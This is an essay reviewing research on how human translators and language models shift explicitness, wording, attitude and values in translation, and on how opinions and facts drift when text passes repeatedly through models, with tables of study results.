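Becher argues that Blum-Kulka never gave a reason why interpreting a text should make the translation more explicit. Translators do fill in gaps as they read, for instance by taking one event to be the cause of the next. But all writers have more in mind than they put on the page, and leave out what readers can work out. Becher sees no reason why translators should not do the same.

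Without such a reason, a statistical difference can mislead. Becher borrows an example from the Second World War, in which bombers were more accurate when they met more enemy fighters. The weather explained this, because on cloudy days the fighters stayed away and the bomber crews couldn't see their targets.

One of Becher's examples shows how the target language can lead a translator to add words. The English sentence *Theorists have tried two schemes* became *Bisher ist mit zwei Hypothesen gearbeitet worden* ("So far, two hypotheses have been worked with"), which drops the theorists and adds *bisher* ("so far"). A literal version would sound odd because *Theoretiker* has negative overtones in German, so the natural solution is a passive. The passive leaves an empty place at the front of the sentence, which the translator filled with the informative *bisher* instead of a meaningless *es*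 ("it"). Someone who counted only additions would record this sentence as evidence of a drive to be explicit.

In his own study, Becher compared English and German business texts with their translations into the other language, identified the shifts by hand, and looked for a cause of each in grammar, vocabulary or readers' expectations. He reports that this essentially worked, and lists factors that regularly lead translators to add or omit information. But an analyst who looks hard enough can find a plausible reason for almost any wording, so Becher's explanations would be more convincing if someone used his list to predict shifts in new texts.

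Comparing both directions of translation gives a stricter test. If German simply uses more connectives (linking words such as *because* and *however*) than English, translators into German will add some and translators into English will drop about as many. Only a surplus of additions would need another explanation. Yung, Scholman and colleagues ran this test on almost 18,000 connectives from European Parliament proceedings in *Investigating Explicitation of Discourse Connectives in Translation using Automatic Annotations* (2023). They used software to match connectives across the two languages, and counted a connective as more explicit if it had no counterpart or a vaguer one.

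| | More explicit than the source, in translations | More explicit than the translation, in originals |
|---|---|---|
| German connectives | 39.8% | 33.4% |
| English connectives | 30.6% | 23.8% |

If differences between the languages explained all explicitation, the two figures in each row would be about equal. Yung and colleagues agree with Becher that these differences explain most of it, but they take the surplus of six or seven points as strong evidence for Blum-Kulka's hypothesis.

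The surplus in English is less impressive on a closer look. Translators into English didn't add more connectives than translators into German dropped (12.3% against 13.8%). The whole surplus comes from connectives that count as more specific than the German ones, and two ordinary word pairs seem to be responsible. *Also* as a translation of *auch* makes up about 8% of the connectives in the translated English, while *also* translated as *auch* makes up under 4% in the original English. *Then* and *dann* show a smaller gap, and together the two pairs account for about seven points. *Also* and *then* are the standard translations, and they count as more specific only because *auch* and *dann* have a wider range of recorded uses. German speakers probably use *auch* and *dann* more often than English speakers use *also* and *then*, and translators reproduced them, which would be interference.

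The German surplus is harder to dismiss, because the translators did add more words there. Yung and colleagues also had a trained translator examine cases where *but* had become *doch* or *jedoch*, which are more specific than the plain *aber*. In 65% of the cases, *aber* would have been equally acceptable. But the translator thought the chosen word sometimes suited the formality of a parliament better in 38% of all the cases, which leaves perhaps a quarter with no obvious explanation. Even those may result from the setting, because the politicians prepared their speeches for listeners and the translators wrote for readers.

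Some evidence also suggests that explicitation depends more on the particular connective than on a general tendency to spell things out. Zufferey and Cartoni, in *A multifactorial analysis of explicitation in translation*, studied causal connectives in English and French. They found that the source or target language made no overall difference to explicitation, while the particular connective had a significant effect. A general tendency would probably affect words of similar meaning more evenly.

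The numbers suggest that translators often make texts more explicit, mostly because of the two languages involved and what readers expect, and that any further effect of translating itself is small.

### Playing safe

Pym suggests that translators' wish to avoid personal risk could explain both of Toury's laws. A translator is often unsure which of several acceptable versions to use and has no time to check. They may write what sounds most normal in the target language, which produces standardisation. They may also produce interference by following the source text, or a version the client has supplied, so that someone else is responsible if it turns out to be wrong.

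Pym cites a small experiment by Lynne Bowker on translation memories, programs that store earlier translations and suggest them for similar sentences. Translators accepted even clearly wrong suggestions. Pym's account implies that both tendencies should weaken where translators gain something by taking risks, though his evidence for this is thin.

Risk explains explicitation less well. A translator who writes "She left because he was drunk" lowers the risk that a reader will miss the connection, but adds the risk of asserting something false. Which risk matters more depends on the text and on who might complain. In *Risk management in translation*, Pym (2025) replies to critics who object, among other things, that the approach assumes a rational translator and neglects accuracy as the translator's main task.

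### Who is speaking in a translation?

Counts of connectives can't show whether a translation is kinder or harsher than its source. Scholars who study attitude in translation mostly argue from individual cases.

Theo Hermans argued in the 1990s that a translated story always contains a second voice, the translator's, which readers usually overlook. They notice it when a text refers to its own language. Descartes, for example, explained in his *Discourse on the Method* why he was writing in French and not in Latin. The Latin translation left that sentence out. In an English translation that keeps it, Descartes says in English that he is writing in French, and the reader notices that someone else chose the words. Examples like this show that the translator is present, but not in which direction the translator tends to change the text.

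In *Translation, Rewriting, and the Manipulation of Literary Fame* (1992), André Lefevere treated translation as a kind of rewriting, like editing or compiling an anthology, which people do under the influence of an ideology and of whoever pays for the work. One of his cases is the first German translation of Anne Frank's diary. Frank wrote that there was no greater hostility in the world than between Germans and Jews. The translator, Anneliese Schütz, changed "Germans" to "these Germans", which limits the accusation to some Germans. She said that a book intended for sale in Germany should not insult Germans.

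Otto Frank, Anne's father, gave a different reason for the wording. Anne had not judged all Germans alike, so he thought the change made her real opinion clearer. The same word can be a commercial compromise or an honest interpretation, and readers can't tell which from the translation alone. Lefevere's case is unusually strong because the people involved explained their reasons.

In *The Translator's Invisibility* (1995), Lawrence Venuti argues that readers rarely notice such changes because English-language publishers and reviewers prize fluency, and a fluent translation gives readers the impression of direct contact with the author. This fluency is close to Toury's standardisation, but Venuti objects to it on political grounds, because it fits foreign writing to the values of the receiving culture. His evidence comes from reviews and translations he selected to make his argument, so it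 shows that this happens but not how often.

Explicitation can also hide a narrator's attitude. The narrator of Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *A Pale View of Hills* describes a neighbour who plans to take her small daughter to America. The reader gradually suspects that the narrator is describing herself and her own daughter, who later killed herself. Near the end she tells the neighbour's child, "if you don't like it over there, we can always come back". That *we* is one of the strongest clues in the book. The Spanish translator wrote *regresaréis*, "you will come back", and in the same scene replaced *the little girl* with the child's name. Both changes make the passage clearer, but together they remove much of the hint.

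Translators made a similar change to Ishiguro's *The Remains of the Day*. Villagers who have mistaken the butler for a gentleman ask about his employer's car as if it were his. He answers with an unfinished sentence that lets them go on believing it without quite telling a lie. The Spanish version completes the sentence with "yes, it is mine", and the Turkish one also adds a "yes", which turns his evasion into a lie.

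An addition can also make it more obvious that the reader shouldn't trust the narrator. In Eduardo Mendoza's comic novel *El misterio de la cripta embrujada*, a psychiatric patient boasts about his long and precise passes in a football match, and the Hebrew translator added "amazingly". Shifts of this kind are easy to find in all three novels because their narrators conceal or distort things, so the novels are a poor basis for estimating how common such shifts are in general.

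Munday's work on evaluative wording comes closest to a method for measuring attitude. In *Evaluation in Translation* (2012) he used a linguistic scheme called appraisal theory, which separates the kind of judgement in a text from its strength and from how much room the wording leaves for disagreement. These can change independently. If a translator rendered *I am inclined to think the closure was a mistake* as *The closure was a serious mistake*, the writer would still disapprove of the closure, but more strongly and without leaving room for disagreement.

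Munday applied the scheme mainly to selected texts and the points in them where translators faced difficult choices, so his results don't give a general rate of change either. To find out whether translators tend to soften opinions or pull them toward their own views, someone would have to score attitude across a large sample that wasn't chosen for its interesting shifts, then compare the results with the translators' opinions.

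## Do models that translate make the same changes, and do values survive?

When language models translate, they make many of the same changes as human translators. They often follow the source text's wording too closely, and sometimes state what the author left implicit. It is harder to say whether attitudes and values survive. In the largest test, the moral concerns in social media posts mostly remained recognisable after translation from English into Polish. Tone and emotion seem less stable, and few researchers have scored an author's stance before and after translation.

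### Translations that sound translated

In *Lost in Literalism* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), three expert translators marked the unnatural passages in 2,700 model translations. Five models, including GPT-4 and two versions of ALMA, which specialises in translation, translated 200 English documents into Chinese and 100 German documents into English. The documents included news articles and posts from the question-and-answer site Quora.

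The translators marked phrases that were too literal and sentences that kept the structure of the original. For example, the German *mehr Lebensqualität zu gewinnen* became *gain more quality of life*, where English speakers would write *improve the quality of life*. Li and colleagues counted a document as significantly unnatural if the marked passages made up more than 20% of it. On average, 45.0% of the English–Chinese translations and 51.1% of the German–English ones exceeded that limit. For English–Chinese, the rate ranged from 36% for the larger ALMA model to 76% for Mistral-7B.

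Human translators also carry over features of the source text, as Toury's law of interference predicts. This is more surprising in a model trained on vast amounts of natural Chinese and English. Li and colleagues attribute it to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of requests and good answers. They had the same experts review 500 translations from ALMA's training data. The experts marked more than 20% of the text as unnatural in 40.4% of the English–Chinese examples and 34.2% of the German–English ones. Professional translators produce most such examples, so the models may have learned the habit from them.

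Two experiments support this explanation. When GPT-4 polished its own translations, the share of unnatural documents fell from 43% to 25%, so it could write more naturally than it did when told to translate. Asking for a natural style from the start did not reliably help. Li and colleagues also trained two small models on examples that a model had polished, or on examples with the most unnatural ones removed. Both changes made the translations more natural.

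But the training examples are probably only part of the cause. The ALMA models were trained on this same data, and the larger one still wrote more natural Chinese than GPT-4.

### The pull of the source text

The source text also makes models favour literal wording. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann, 2026) takes 600 subtitle sentences that an older translation program had put into awkward Swedish and pairs each with a more idiomatic version by a native speaker. The paper then compares the probabilities that 16 small models gave the two versions, adjusting for length.

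The best model, a version of Gemma 3 12B, preferred the idiomatic Swedish 58% of the time without the English sentence, and 49% of the time when given the sentence and asked to translate it. The preference fell in all 16 models, by between 7 and 17 points. The source text therefore made the models' Swedish less natural than their priors alone would have. Showing the models some of the preceding dialogue reversed part of the drop.

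GPT-5 did much better than the older program. The annotators considered its translations as acceptable as the human versions in about 40% of cases and better in 6%. Some of its faults changed the speaker's attitude. "Why don't you go get some sleep?" is a caring suggestion in English, but GPT-5's nearly word-for-word Swedish sounds more like a demand for a reason. A literal version of "Poor little thing" uses *sak*, a word for objects, and could come across as rude. A reader who compared only the tone of the two texts might think the model tends to be cold, when it had only copied an English construction.

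### Explanations, stock phrases and inventions

In *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, Vasileva and Sim (2026) studied words that models add when they translate. They work for Language Weaver, a machine translation company, and took some of their examples from its commercial work. The last translation in the table is into Dutch and the rest are into Italian.

| English text | Translation, put back into English |
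|---|---|
| "Al's was around the corner" | Al's shop was around the corner |
| "Biden's DOJ" | Biden's Department of Justice |
| "a view of the sea" | a breathtaking view of the sea |
| "At least give us an option" | Please give us the option |
| "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" | North Korea's nuclear and ballistic missile program |

The first two are explicitation of the kind a good human translator might use. *Breathtaking view* looks more like standardisation, because *vista mozzafiato* is a stock phrase in Italian travel writing, but here it adds praise the author didn't give. *Please* turns a complaint into a polite request.

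The North Korean example is harder to classify. A human translator who had seen the country's name in the previous sentence could reasonably repeat it. But the English sentence alone doesn't identify the country, and other countries have had such programmes. If the model saw only that sentence, it probably supplied the country from what it learned in training.

It isn't clear how often models do this. The company's linguists found additions in 22 of 197 English–Italian translations. A program that looked for words without a counterpart in the source flagged 59 more, but only three of those were strictly explicitation. Many of the others were ordinary differences in phrasing or errors by the program. These translations date from 2023, while Vasileva and Sim found their clearest explicitations in output from 2025. Their examples show that models make texts more explicit, but they did not count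 omissions, so it isn't known whether models do this more often than they make texts less explicit.

Evidence for standardisation is mixed too. Older translation programs used a noticeably smaller vocabulary than people. In the Swedish sentences, GPT-5 came close to the human versions on a crude measure of vocabulary, the number of different words as a share of all words. The share was 33.0% for the older program, 34.8% for GPT-5 and 35.0% for the human versions.

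### Models and professionals on the same passages

Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2026) directly compared human and machine translations in *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation*. They had six open-weight models translate 960 English passages that professionals had already translated into 54 languages and regional varieties. They scored literalness from 0 (very free) to 1 (very literal) by combining several measures, such as how closely the translation's grammar matches the original's and how many words line up one to one.

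The human translations scored 0.582, Gemma 4 31B scored 0.594, and Qwen3 8B scored between 0.617 and 0.623. So models make the same kind of change to a greater degree, though the gap is narrow for the best of them. The index also counts similarity of meaning as literalness, so a translation could seem freer because its meaning had drifted from the original. Marmonier and colleagues limited this problem by excluding translations with poor quality scores.

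The difference was much larger when the task was to improve an existing translation. The drafts were already the work of professionals. Human revisers changed 52.2% of the passages, and the models changed between 87% and 99%. The humans were more likely to revise literal passages and the models free ones, but these tendencies were very weak, with correlations of 0.03 for the humans and about −0.07 to −0.10 for the models. Someone who asks one of these models to check a good translation will probably find most passages changed.

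### Does a speaker's party affect the translation?

Lerner and Yvon (2025), in *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs*, tested whether models translate some politicians better than others. They took 23,386 sentences from European Parliament speeches from 2011, each available in 21 languages, and had five models translate them in all 420 directions. They compared the results with the Parliament's own translations using two automatic measures, one that counts overlapping words and one that uses a neural network trained to predict human ratings.

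Scores for different language pairs aren't comparable, so Lerner and Yvon ranked the eight political groups within each pair. The best-translated group got 7 points and the worst got 0. If a model treated all groups alike, each would average about 3.5. These are the averages for the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, with the groups arranged roughly from left to right.

| Political group | Word overlap | Predicted rating |
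|---|---|---|
| United Left/Nordic Green Left | 1.06 | 0.34 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 5.08 | 5.47 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 3.81 | 1.06 |
| Liberals and Democrats | 4.73 | 5.16 |
| European People's Party | 4.65 | 5.81 |
| Conservatives and Reformists | 3.33 | 4.32 |
| Freedom and Democracy | 3.33 | 3.44 |
| Members outside any group | 2.00 | 2.40 |

The large mainstream groups did best, and the United Left and the members outside any group generally did worst, so results did not rise or fall steadily from left to right. The rankings were similar for the other four models.

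Rankings can make small differences look large, because a group that always comes last by a small margin still gets 0. For translations into English, the average word-overlap scores ranged only from 39.8 to 41.6 out of 100. The groups also talked about different subjects, but Lerner and Yvon found that party had an effect separate from topic. Style could also matter, because speakers from mainstream groups may use more of the set phrases that models translate easily.

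A low score also doesn't show what went wrong. The model might have softened a speech, mistranslated a technical term or chosen a good wording that differed from the official one. The study therefore provides evidence of unequal quality, but not about whether the translations changed the opinions the speakers expressed.

### Moral concerns in Polish

Skórski (2026), in *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, came closer to measuring values. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated 51,744 Reddit and Twitter posts from English into Polish. Human annotators had labelled the English posts for five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For example, a post asking readers to respect their elders would count under authority.

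The embeddings of a post and its translation had an average similarity of 0.889, where 1 is a perfect match. Skórski then trained one set of classifiers to recognise the five concerns in the English posts and another to do so in the Polish ones. Each score below is the chance that a classifier ranks a random post with the label above a random post without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Moral concern | Reddit, English | Reddit, Polish | Twitter, English | Twitter, Polish |
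|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 0.801 | 0.785 | 0.837 | 0.818 |
| Care | 0.850 | 0.843 | 0.845 | 0.835 |
| Fairness | 0.776 | 0.771 | 0.843 | 0.830 |
| Loyalty | 0.785 | 0.775 | 0.806 | 0.792 |
| Sanctity | 0.766 | 0.765 | 0.813 | 0.802 |

The losses are small, and the largest is for authority. Skórski suggests that Polish speakers express authority differently, but nobody relabelled the posts in Polish, so this remains a guess.

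The results are good evidence that a Polish reader could still tell which moral concerns a post raises, but weaker evidence that its values survive. A post that defends the police and one that attacks them can both be about authority, so a translation could reverse the author's opinion without changing the label. The Polish classifiers also learned from the translated posts. If Claude had softened every post about loyalty in the same way, the classifier would have learned to recognise the softer wording, and its score might not have fallen. This method is therefore worst at detecting consistent shifts, which matter most for directional bias.

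Skórski also had Claude Sonnet review about 200 translations from each of ten sets of posts. It found no problems in 94.6% of them, though a model may overlook faults in translations by a model from the same family. In one of the problem cases, a Reddit user asked whether it was wrong to have been "sleeping with her" to break up a couple, and the Polish translation used a much cruder verb. The translation instructions may have encouraged this kind of change. Claude was instructed to preserve tone exactly, but a sample translation for Twitter posts replaced *smh* ("shaking my head") with a strong swear word.

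### Emotion in fiction

A translation can keep an author's subject and opinions and still lose some of the feeling. *Emotion Profiling in LLM-Based Literary Translation* (Castaldo, Monti and Castilho, 2026) compared Italian versions of 121 passages from Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake*. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral each translated the passages, and professional literary translators then revised the results. The comparison also included a published human translation.

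The researchers checked each version against a list of Italian words associated with emotions. Words on the list made up 33.3% of the human translation, 32.7% of GPT-4's and 31.4% of Mistral's, so the overall differences were slight.

The versions differed more in the most emotional sentences. Castaldo and colleagues took the 20 sentences with the highest emotional intensity in the human translation and counted how many came close to that intensity in the other versions. They report that 38% to 46% did in the models' translations, but the counts printed beside those percentages are five or six out of 20, which would be 25% to 30%. (The percentages would fit a total of 13.) After professionals revised the translations, the count rose from five to eight for GPT-3.5 and from six to seven for GPT-4, but fell from six to four for Mistral.

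This comparison was bound to favour the human translation, because the sentences were chosen for their extremely high emotion scores in that translation. Such sentences will tend to score lower in any other version, including one by a second human translator. Castaldo and colleagues also did not measure the emotion in Atwood's English, so they cannot rule out that the published translator intensified some of these sentences.

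In a second experiment, the researchers did use the source texts. A small language model, TowerPlus-2B, and an older translation system translated Italian science fiction from the story-sharing site Wattpad into English, about a million words and word pieces in all. Both translations contained more emotional words than the originals, perhaps partly because the researchers' word list was made for English and later adapted to Italian, so it may match more words in English text. Comparing the two systems avoids this problem because both wrote in English. TowerPlus used more words associated with trust, surprise and anticipation, and the two differed most in highly emotional passages. The differences were modest but consistent, which suggests that models can have their own tendencies in emotional wording.

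### A recipe in the enemy's language

Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov (2026), in *We're Cooked!*, used recipes to look for political assumptions. They asked eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek v4 Flash, to translate English recipes, some for a national dish and others for pancakes. The requests, written in 17 languages, identified the target language only as that of an "aggressor", "enemy", "coloniser" or "neighbour". The experiment produced 15,680 responses.

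The models often picked a target language without asking which one the user meant. Russian was the most common choice other than English, and all eight models chose it for requests in Ukrainian, Georgian, Armenian and Azerbaijani. Requests in Hebrew led to translations into Arabic. Changing the charged word in the request could change the result. Mistral Large answered some requests in Spanish with a Russian translation when the word was "aggressor", but produced almost no translations into any language when it was "coloniser". GPT-5 and Claude asked for clarification more often than the other models.

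The request didn't name a target language, so this experiment tests how a model fills a gap in an instruction, not how it translates a text. A user who asks for a Russian translation leaves no such gap. The choice of language also doesn't reveal a political opinion, because when someone writing in Ukrainian mentions an aggressor, Russian is a sensible guess about what they mean, whatever the model's own leaning. Gorovaia and colleagues also warn against inferring intent.

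They also summarise a 2025 study by Levit and colleagues, which found that translations from Hebrew into English leaned left and translations from English into Hebrew leaned right, though not in every model. A model with one fixed political leaning should push both in the same direction, so this reversal looks more like an association between each language and the opinions common in its texts.

### Where the likeness ends

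Models resemble human translators most in interference and less in explicitation. Some of the causes are the same, because models learn from human translations and deal with the same differences between languages. But Pym's explanation for human caution, that translators avoid choices a client could blame them for, doesn't easily apply to a model, which has no client or reputation to protect.

Models' writing can resemble translation even when they aren't translating. Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, trained classifiers to distinguish human translations from original writing, then applied them to text that Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B had written directly in five languages. In every language, some of the text resembled translation, and the resemblance was greater outside English.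 Although the models had no source text, they may have carried over English patterns from their training or imitated the many translated pages on the web. Their English also showed some of these features, so part of the resemblance may just be the way models write.

Researchers can't yet compare how models and human translators handle attitudes, because the large studies of models measured quality, moral topic or emotional vocabulary, and the work on human translators relies on selected cases. To make the comparison, they would need human and model translations of the same opinionated texts, and readers of both languages to judge the stance.

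## What happens when text passes through models again and again?

A text may pass through several models before anyone acts on it. A manager might have one model polish a report, a colleague might have another summarise it, and a client abroad might have a third translate the summary. Small shifts in the same direction can add up until the text no longer supports its author's position. The shifts can also stop after two or three passes, because a model often leaves text in its own style alone. Experiments have come close to both outcomes, and much of the difference comes from the instructions researchers gave the models.

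### How a small shift grows

Suppose a number from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) describes a text's opinion on some proposal. Tsirtsis and colleagues use a simple rule for what a model does to that number:

f(x) = mx + (1 − m)v

Here x is the opinion in the text the model receives, and f(x) is the opinion in the text it returns. The model leaves an opinion of v unchanged and pulls every other opinion toward v. The number m is the share of the distance from v that remains after one pass.

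With m = 0.9 and v = 0.7, a text at 0.2 moves to 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.25. Few authors would notice. But the next model starts from 0.25, and after n passes the opinion is

v + mⁿ(x − v)

After ten passes, a text that starts at 0.2 reaches about 0.53. It changes sides at the ninth pass, although no single pass moves it by more than 0.05. A text that starts at 0.9 falls to about 0.77 over the same ten passes, so the gap between the two texts shrinks from 0.7 to about 0.24.

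Over many passes, the total shift approaches the first shift divided by 1 − m. That is ten times the first shift when m = 0.9, but only about 1.7 times when m = 0.4. One pass isn't enough to tell these cases apart, because a shift of 0.05 could come from a weak pull toward a distant point or a strong pull toward a near one.

### Chains of learners

Psychologists studied this kind of repetition before chatbots existed. In iterated learning, each person learns from the previous learner's examples, then produces examples for the next, much as children learn a language from adults who once learned it too. Griffiths and Kalish (2007) proved in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* that under certain conditions such a chain ends up reflecting only the learners' prior, whatever the first learner saw.

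In the proof, a learner sees data d and weighs each hypothesis h by Bayes' rule:

p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) × p(h)

The prior, p(h), is how probable the learner considers h before seeing the data, and p(d | h) is how probable the data would be if h were true. The learner picks a hypothesis at random according to these probabilities and produces new data from it. The prior affects every step, while the original data are only one piece of evidence, so their influence fades.

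With two hypotheses, the theorem gives the same numbers as the rule for texts. Suppose that each learner ends up for or against a proposal. Someone who learns from an opponent becomes a supporter 7% of the time, and someone who learns from a supporter becomes an opponent 3% of the time. If 20% of chains start with a supporter, 25% have a supporter after one step, 53% after ten and 70% in the long run, which is the learners' prior. Each chain keeps switching sides and only the proportion of supporters settles, whereas under the rule for texts every text moves toward 0.7.

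The theorem holds only if all the learners share one prior and know how the previous learner produced the data. The chain must not get stuck on any hypothesis or repeat a fixed cycle. No new information can enter after the start, so the theorem doesn't apply if a person checks each version against the original.

The learners also have to pick a hypothesis at random, weighted by probability, rather than always choose the most probable one. For example, suppose learners have a prior of 0.7 for the proposal and get a signal that matches the previous learner's view 60% of the time. Even after a signal against the proposal, "for" remains more probable (0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, compared with 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18). Learners who always choose the more probable hypothesis will therefore all end up in favour, which exaggerates their prior. If the signal matches 90% of the time, they will always follow it, and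 the chains will split evenly instead of reflecting the prior. It isn't obvious which kind of learner a language model resembles, and *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) proposes a way to tell them apart.

An experiment with people supported the theorem. In *Iterated Learning*, Kalish and colleagues (2007) had participants learn how one quantity depends on another. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) reports that the chains settled on a rising straight line within four generations, whatever relationship they began with. It also describes later work that found similar behaviour in learners that do not follow Bayes' rule.

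In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) used the theorem to measure GPT-4's priors. They gave GPT-4 a man's age and asked how long he would live. Software then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, and asked again. They ran 100 chains of 12 rounds on each of several subjects, and the resulting priors looked much like those from human chains. When the question was how often a coin lands heads, most chains ended near 0% or 100%, so chains that converge on a prior don't always move toward the middle.

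This method assumes that a model roughly follows Bayes' rule when it responds to its prompt. Software produced the data at each step of the experiment, so the results do not show what happens when a model rewrites its own text.

### Editing, retelling and translating in chains

A model that edits the same text repeatedly can stop changing it within a few passes. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 edit 50 abstracts from a machine learning conference ten times each, telling it to improve the writing and preserve the content. At temperature 0, the first pass changed about 6% of the text and the tenth changed almost nothing. Every abstract reached a version that GPT-5.5 returned unchanged, after 2.6 passes on average. At the default temperature, the changes shrank by about 60% with each pass until only small fluctuations were left.

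That is like m = 0.4 in the rule for texts, although these figures measure changes in wording, not opinion. Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared versions of ten abstracts and found no loss of technical meaning. Conference abstracts contain few contested opinions for a model to change, so the result is most relevant to light editing of factual text.

It also breaks a condition of the theorem, because the chain can't leave a version that the model returns unchanged, and each abstract stopped at its own version. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tended to cycle through the same few versions of a text over 15 rounds of paraphrasing, which breaks another condition. In both cases the final text still depends on the original, so the theorem doesn't automatically apply to editing.

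Looser instructions allow more change. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, sent 20 human-written texts down chains of 50 calls to the same model, using six models in all. The models had to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. Perez and colleagues then fitted a straight line that predicts a property of the final text from the same property of the original:

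final = I + s × initial

The line implies a resting point, or attractor, at I / (1 − s), with a strength of 1 − s. This is the same rule as for texts, with s in place of m and the attractor in place of v, except that applying it once covers all 50 steps. Perez and colleagues avoid calling the attractor a prior because they do not want to assume that models have priors as people do.

Rephrasing had the weakest attractors and continuing the strongest. Toxicity (rude or disrespectful language) quickly fell almost to zero, while rephrasing left the spread of positive and negative texts largely unchanged. With two of the Llama models, the texts ended up in two groups, one more positive than the other, which a rule with a single v can't produce.

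Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, found clearer evidence of a pull to the middle. They gave Gemini 3.0 Flash an invented 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate three libraries and told it to "share the important parts" with the next AI agent. After 100 steps, an average of 8.8 of the 26 details they tracked remained, and most of the losses came in the first 20 steps. People's names and the cost tended to survive, while the council's 6–3 vote, the survey percentages and hedges such as "likely to increase" tended to disappear.

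In other chains, texts that began with different degrees of certainty converged on moderate confidence, and emotional texts became calmer. Strong arguments survived alongside competing ones, while weaker but valid points dropped out. People who read the final versions rated them as more credible and polished than the originals, but remembered fewer facts and saw less balance in them. The models were in effect asked to summarise repeatedly, so some loss of detail was inevitable, but readers could not tell from the polished result how much was missing.

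Other chains also lost details gradually. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026), a model rephrased medical notes five times. Software trained on the rephrased notes still predicted about as well whether a patient would return to hospital, but it was worse at assigning diagnosis codes, which depend on finer details. *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes 11 rounds of edits meant to make arguments more appropriate. Each edit stayed close to the previous version, but together the edits replaced some of the author's intent with generic, acceptable text.

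Changes can also accumulate without favouring any side. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. In the original version of one news item, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrecked a £50,000 car. In the version after ten rounds through Thai, a bus was fined $50,000. In the version after 100 rounds, there was an explosion and a small car received $50,000 in compensation.

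With the better of the two main models, news articles lost facts more than four times as fast when translated through Thai as through French. Stricter instructions slowed the loss, and the French chain held steady after the first two rounds when the temperature was close to 0. The models had only seven to nine billion parameters, so larger ones would probably do better.

### Writing a position and reading it back

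Most studies of these chains measured wording, facts or tone. Liu and colleagues measured whether a position stays the same when one call to a model writes an argument based on it and a second call identifies the position from that argument.

The results for each proposition fit into a five-by-five table, known as a transition matrix. Each row is an assigned position, and the numbers along it are the percentages of arguments that came back as each of the five positions. This invented matrix describes a model that exaggerates:

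| Assigned position | Agree strongly | Agree | Neutral | Disagree | Disagree strongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 95 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agree | 70 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neutral | 0 | 10 | 80 | 10 | 0 |
| Disagree | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| Disagree strongly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 95 |

The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, shows the share of arguments that kept their position. Its average is the stance preservation rate, which here is (95 + 30 + 80 + 30 + 95) / 5 = 66%, compared with the 20% that guessing would give.

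Liu and colleagues ran 100 trials for each position on each of their 112 propositions. The first four results columns below show the percentage of arguments that kept their position. The last two show the percentage of all arguments that became stronger on the same side, and the percentage that became weaker or neutral.

| Model | All positions | Agree | Neutral | Disagree | Stronger | Weaker or neutral |
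|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 68.6 | 59.9 | 80.0 | 16.8 | 24.4 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.3 | 50.5 | 85.1 | 16.1 | 19.1 | 2.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.3 | 67.4 | 67.5 | 64.2 | 12.2 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.3 | 14.7 | 70.3 | 13.6 | 32.8 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57.0 | 10.8 | 71.7 | 31.0 | 24.6 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3 A3B | 54.5 | 26.8 | 40.2 | 44.1 | 21.6 | 6.6 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 51.9 | 34.8 | 92.0 | 11.4 | 16.5 | 12.3 |
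| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.4 | 76.8 | 44.2 | 10.4 | 17.4 | 9.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 43.8 | 48.4 | 31.3 | 24.4 | 15.8 | 8.7 |

No model reached 70%, and eight of the nine did worst on "Agree" or "Disagree". GPT-5.4 did worse than the older GPT-4.1 because it made most moderate positions strong. It did this in 32.8% of all arguments, and only two-fifths of them started from a moderate position, so it strengthened about four in five of those. If models just found strength hard to judge, they should have weakened positions about as often as they strengthened them.

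Most remedies barely helped. GPT-4o mini's rate stayed between 56.9% and 58.9% when Liu and colleagues added examples, shuffled the answer options, asked the model to name the position before choosing a letter, or told it to check its work. GPT-5.4 improved from 59.3% to 63.7% when it had to review its work as an impartial third party, and to 77.5% when it could also reason at medium effort before answering. But the extra reasoning also reduced the share of neutral arguments that stayed neutral from 72.1% to 60.7%.

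Nine people read 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments on whether the world should abandon AI, to test whether the errors came from the model's writing or its reading. The majority judged all 20 arguments written from "Agree" to be on the opposite side, so that error came from the writing. They read the arguments written from "Disagree" as moderate, but GPT-5.4 consistently read them as strong, so the exaggeration came from its reading. This check covered only one proposition, an unusual one for an AI model, and the split between writing and reading errors could differ on others.

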